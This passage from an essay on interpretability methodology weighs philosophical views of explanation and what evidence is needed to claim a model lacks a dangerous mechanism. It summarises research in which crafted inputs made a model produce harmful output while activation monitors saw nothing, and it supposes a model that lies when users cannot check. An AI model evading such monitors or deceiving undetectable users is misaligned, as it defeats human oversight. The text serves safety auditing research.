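Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss two philosophical views on which researchers don't need a unique explanation. One is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which says a good scientific theory has to be right about what people can observe. Scientists can accept and use such a theory without believing what it says about things they can't observe. Similarly, a researcher could use a dictionary of features to predict and steer a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts.

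It is not obvious how to apply constructive empiricism to a network, because researchers can observe every activation. They can't observe what an activation stands for, so a constructive empiricist could be certain that a direction exists and affects the output but decline to say whether it represents honesty. This position is coherent and would remove a lot of speculation from the field, but it would also leave out much of what people hope to learn from interpretability, such as whether a model is being honest.

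Pragmatists judge an idea by the practical difference it makes, and Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in a similar way. Nanda and his colleagues recommend a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. An advantage is that a method can't succeed merely by producing features that look interpretable.

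Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. Researchers still have to rule out explanations on which the method would succeed at the stand-in task but fail at the real goal. For example, some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when the user rephrases the question. Testing an edit with only one wording doesn't show whether it changed the fact itself or only the model's response to that wording.

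BERT shows how much the intended use of a structural finding matters. Probes can identify parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but when researchers removed the information the probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. That result doesn't matter for labeling nouns and verbs, but it means that changing BERT's representation of nouns will probably have little effect on its predictions.

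How much uniqueness researchers need also depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest the following minimum requirements:

| Use | What the evidence has to settle |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | the activation space, up to changes that keep linearly separable classes separable |
| Steering a model | which group of dimensions carries the concept |
| Editing knowledge | each individual element |

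On this view, two dictionaries that disagree about every entry could still be equally good for classification, but a researcher who wanted to edit a single fact would have to find out which of them, if either, had isolated it. These requirements are proposals, and Joshi and colleagues say researchers still need to test which ones are sufficient in practice. But the requirements improve on the general advice to be pragmatic, because they specify when a disagreement between readings matters.

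### Which disagreements are about evidence

Some of the dispute is about the word "function". Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes explanations in terms of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, but they still want to know what a network's parts compute and how those parts produce its behaviour. Craver uses "function" for much the same thing, a part's role in a mechanism. All three could therefore agree about a circuit and disagree only about whether to call its contribution a function.

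Craver's claim that every mechanism is for some phenomenon is close to a definition. No experiment on a network could refute it, so a researcher who discovers a circuit without a functional theory has not produced a counterexample.

Researchers add to the confusion by how they describe their results. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three questions about a model that refuses harmful requests: whether certain activations predict refusal, whether changing them makes refusal more or less common, and whether a particular change would have produced a refusal on one occasion when the model complied. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers might write that a layer "encodes" a concept when they had shown only that a probe could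 detect it.

The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute it to the field's immature terminology, not to unreliable findings. Still, two researchers could easily argue about whether a structural finding needs a functional theory when one takes "encodes" to mean that a probe can recover the information and the other takes it to mean that the network uses the information.

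The remaining disagreement about which approach works better is empirical. Researchers could test it with networks compiled from known programs. One team would receive the weights and several theories of what the network might be doing, some of them wrong. Another team would receive only the weights and the ability to run the network. The organisers could compare how often each team found the right program and how often it confidently reported a wrong one. Existing successes don't settle the question. Theory led researchers to the belief states, but close study of the weights led them to the curve circuit, and nobody has counted either approach's failures.

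Even before such a test, people who favour function have to accept that knowing the task does not settle which algorithm the network uses, and that a bad choice of behaviour can produce a misleading finding like the Donkey Kong transistor. People who favour structure have to accept that someone chose the behaviour, and that they cannot decide between some readings without looking beyond the part they are studying. Those who think an explanation need not be unique have to say what they intend to do with it, because a reading that is good enough for one use may fail at another.

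### Claiming that a mechanism is absent

The dispute matters most when someone claims that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Suppose a company wants to show that its model contains nothing that would make it deceive users. Before exploring the network, the researchers have to say what would count as deception, and whether it includes telling a convenient falsehood that the model represents as true. Claims of absence therefore require some account of function first, although that account need not specify how the mechanism would work.

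Showing that a model lacks a mechanism takes stronger evidence than showing that it has one. One clear example is enough to show that a model can do something. But if researchers find a circuit for deception, remove it, and see the deception stop in their tests, they have shown only that the circuit mattered in those tests. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that changing a part can change a behaviour even if the part is not necessary for it. In experiments on the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from a language model that was recalling facts, and later layers typically restored about 70% of the lost effect.

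A model can also produce the same behaviour with very different activations. Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output, searching for inputs that would make the model produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. When they retrained a monitor on the successful attacks, they could find new ones, and they repeated this more than 70 times. The results show that the absence of a familiar pattern is poor evidence that the behaviour is absent, although deliberate attacks don't show that models hide harmful activity in normal use.

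Researchers can measure how well a search works by planting known mechanisms in copies of a model and seeing how many they find. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 10% chance that the real model has a dangerous mechanism. If their search finds 90% of such mechanisms and never gives a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. But if real mechanisms are harder to find than planted ones, and the search would catch only 20% of them, finding nothing lowers it only to about 8%. Nobody can be sure how closely the planted mechanisms resemble the real ones.

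Rival interpretations that are harmless elsewhere can matter a great deal here. Suppose a neuron is active when the user seems to be an expert, and the model is more honest when the neuron is active. The neuron might represent expertise, which the model uses to decide how much detail to give, or it might represent whether the user is likely to notice a lie. If experts are the only users in the test data who can check the answers, both interpretations fit. A pragmatist who only wants to make the model more honest could increase the neuron's activation and ignore the difference, but someone who wants to report that the model doesn't track whether it will be caught lying has to rule out the second interpretation, for example by testing experts who can't check an answer and beginners who can.

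Researchers can avoid the problem by making a claim about behaviour instead. The guarantees for networks that multiply permutations hold even if the explanation behind them is wrong. A similar proof could show that a model never gives a particular output on a given set of inputs, whatever mechanisms it contains. So far, researchers have produced such proofs only for very small networks. The proofs also require a precise definition of the forbidden output, which is easy to write for a wrong sum but very hard for a deceptive answer.

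Without such a proof, a safety team can still report which mechanisms it looked for, on which inputs, and what share of the planted ones it found. This claim is much weaker than "the model has no dangerous mechanism", but other researchers could check it and try to find what the search missed.
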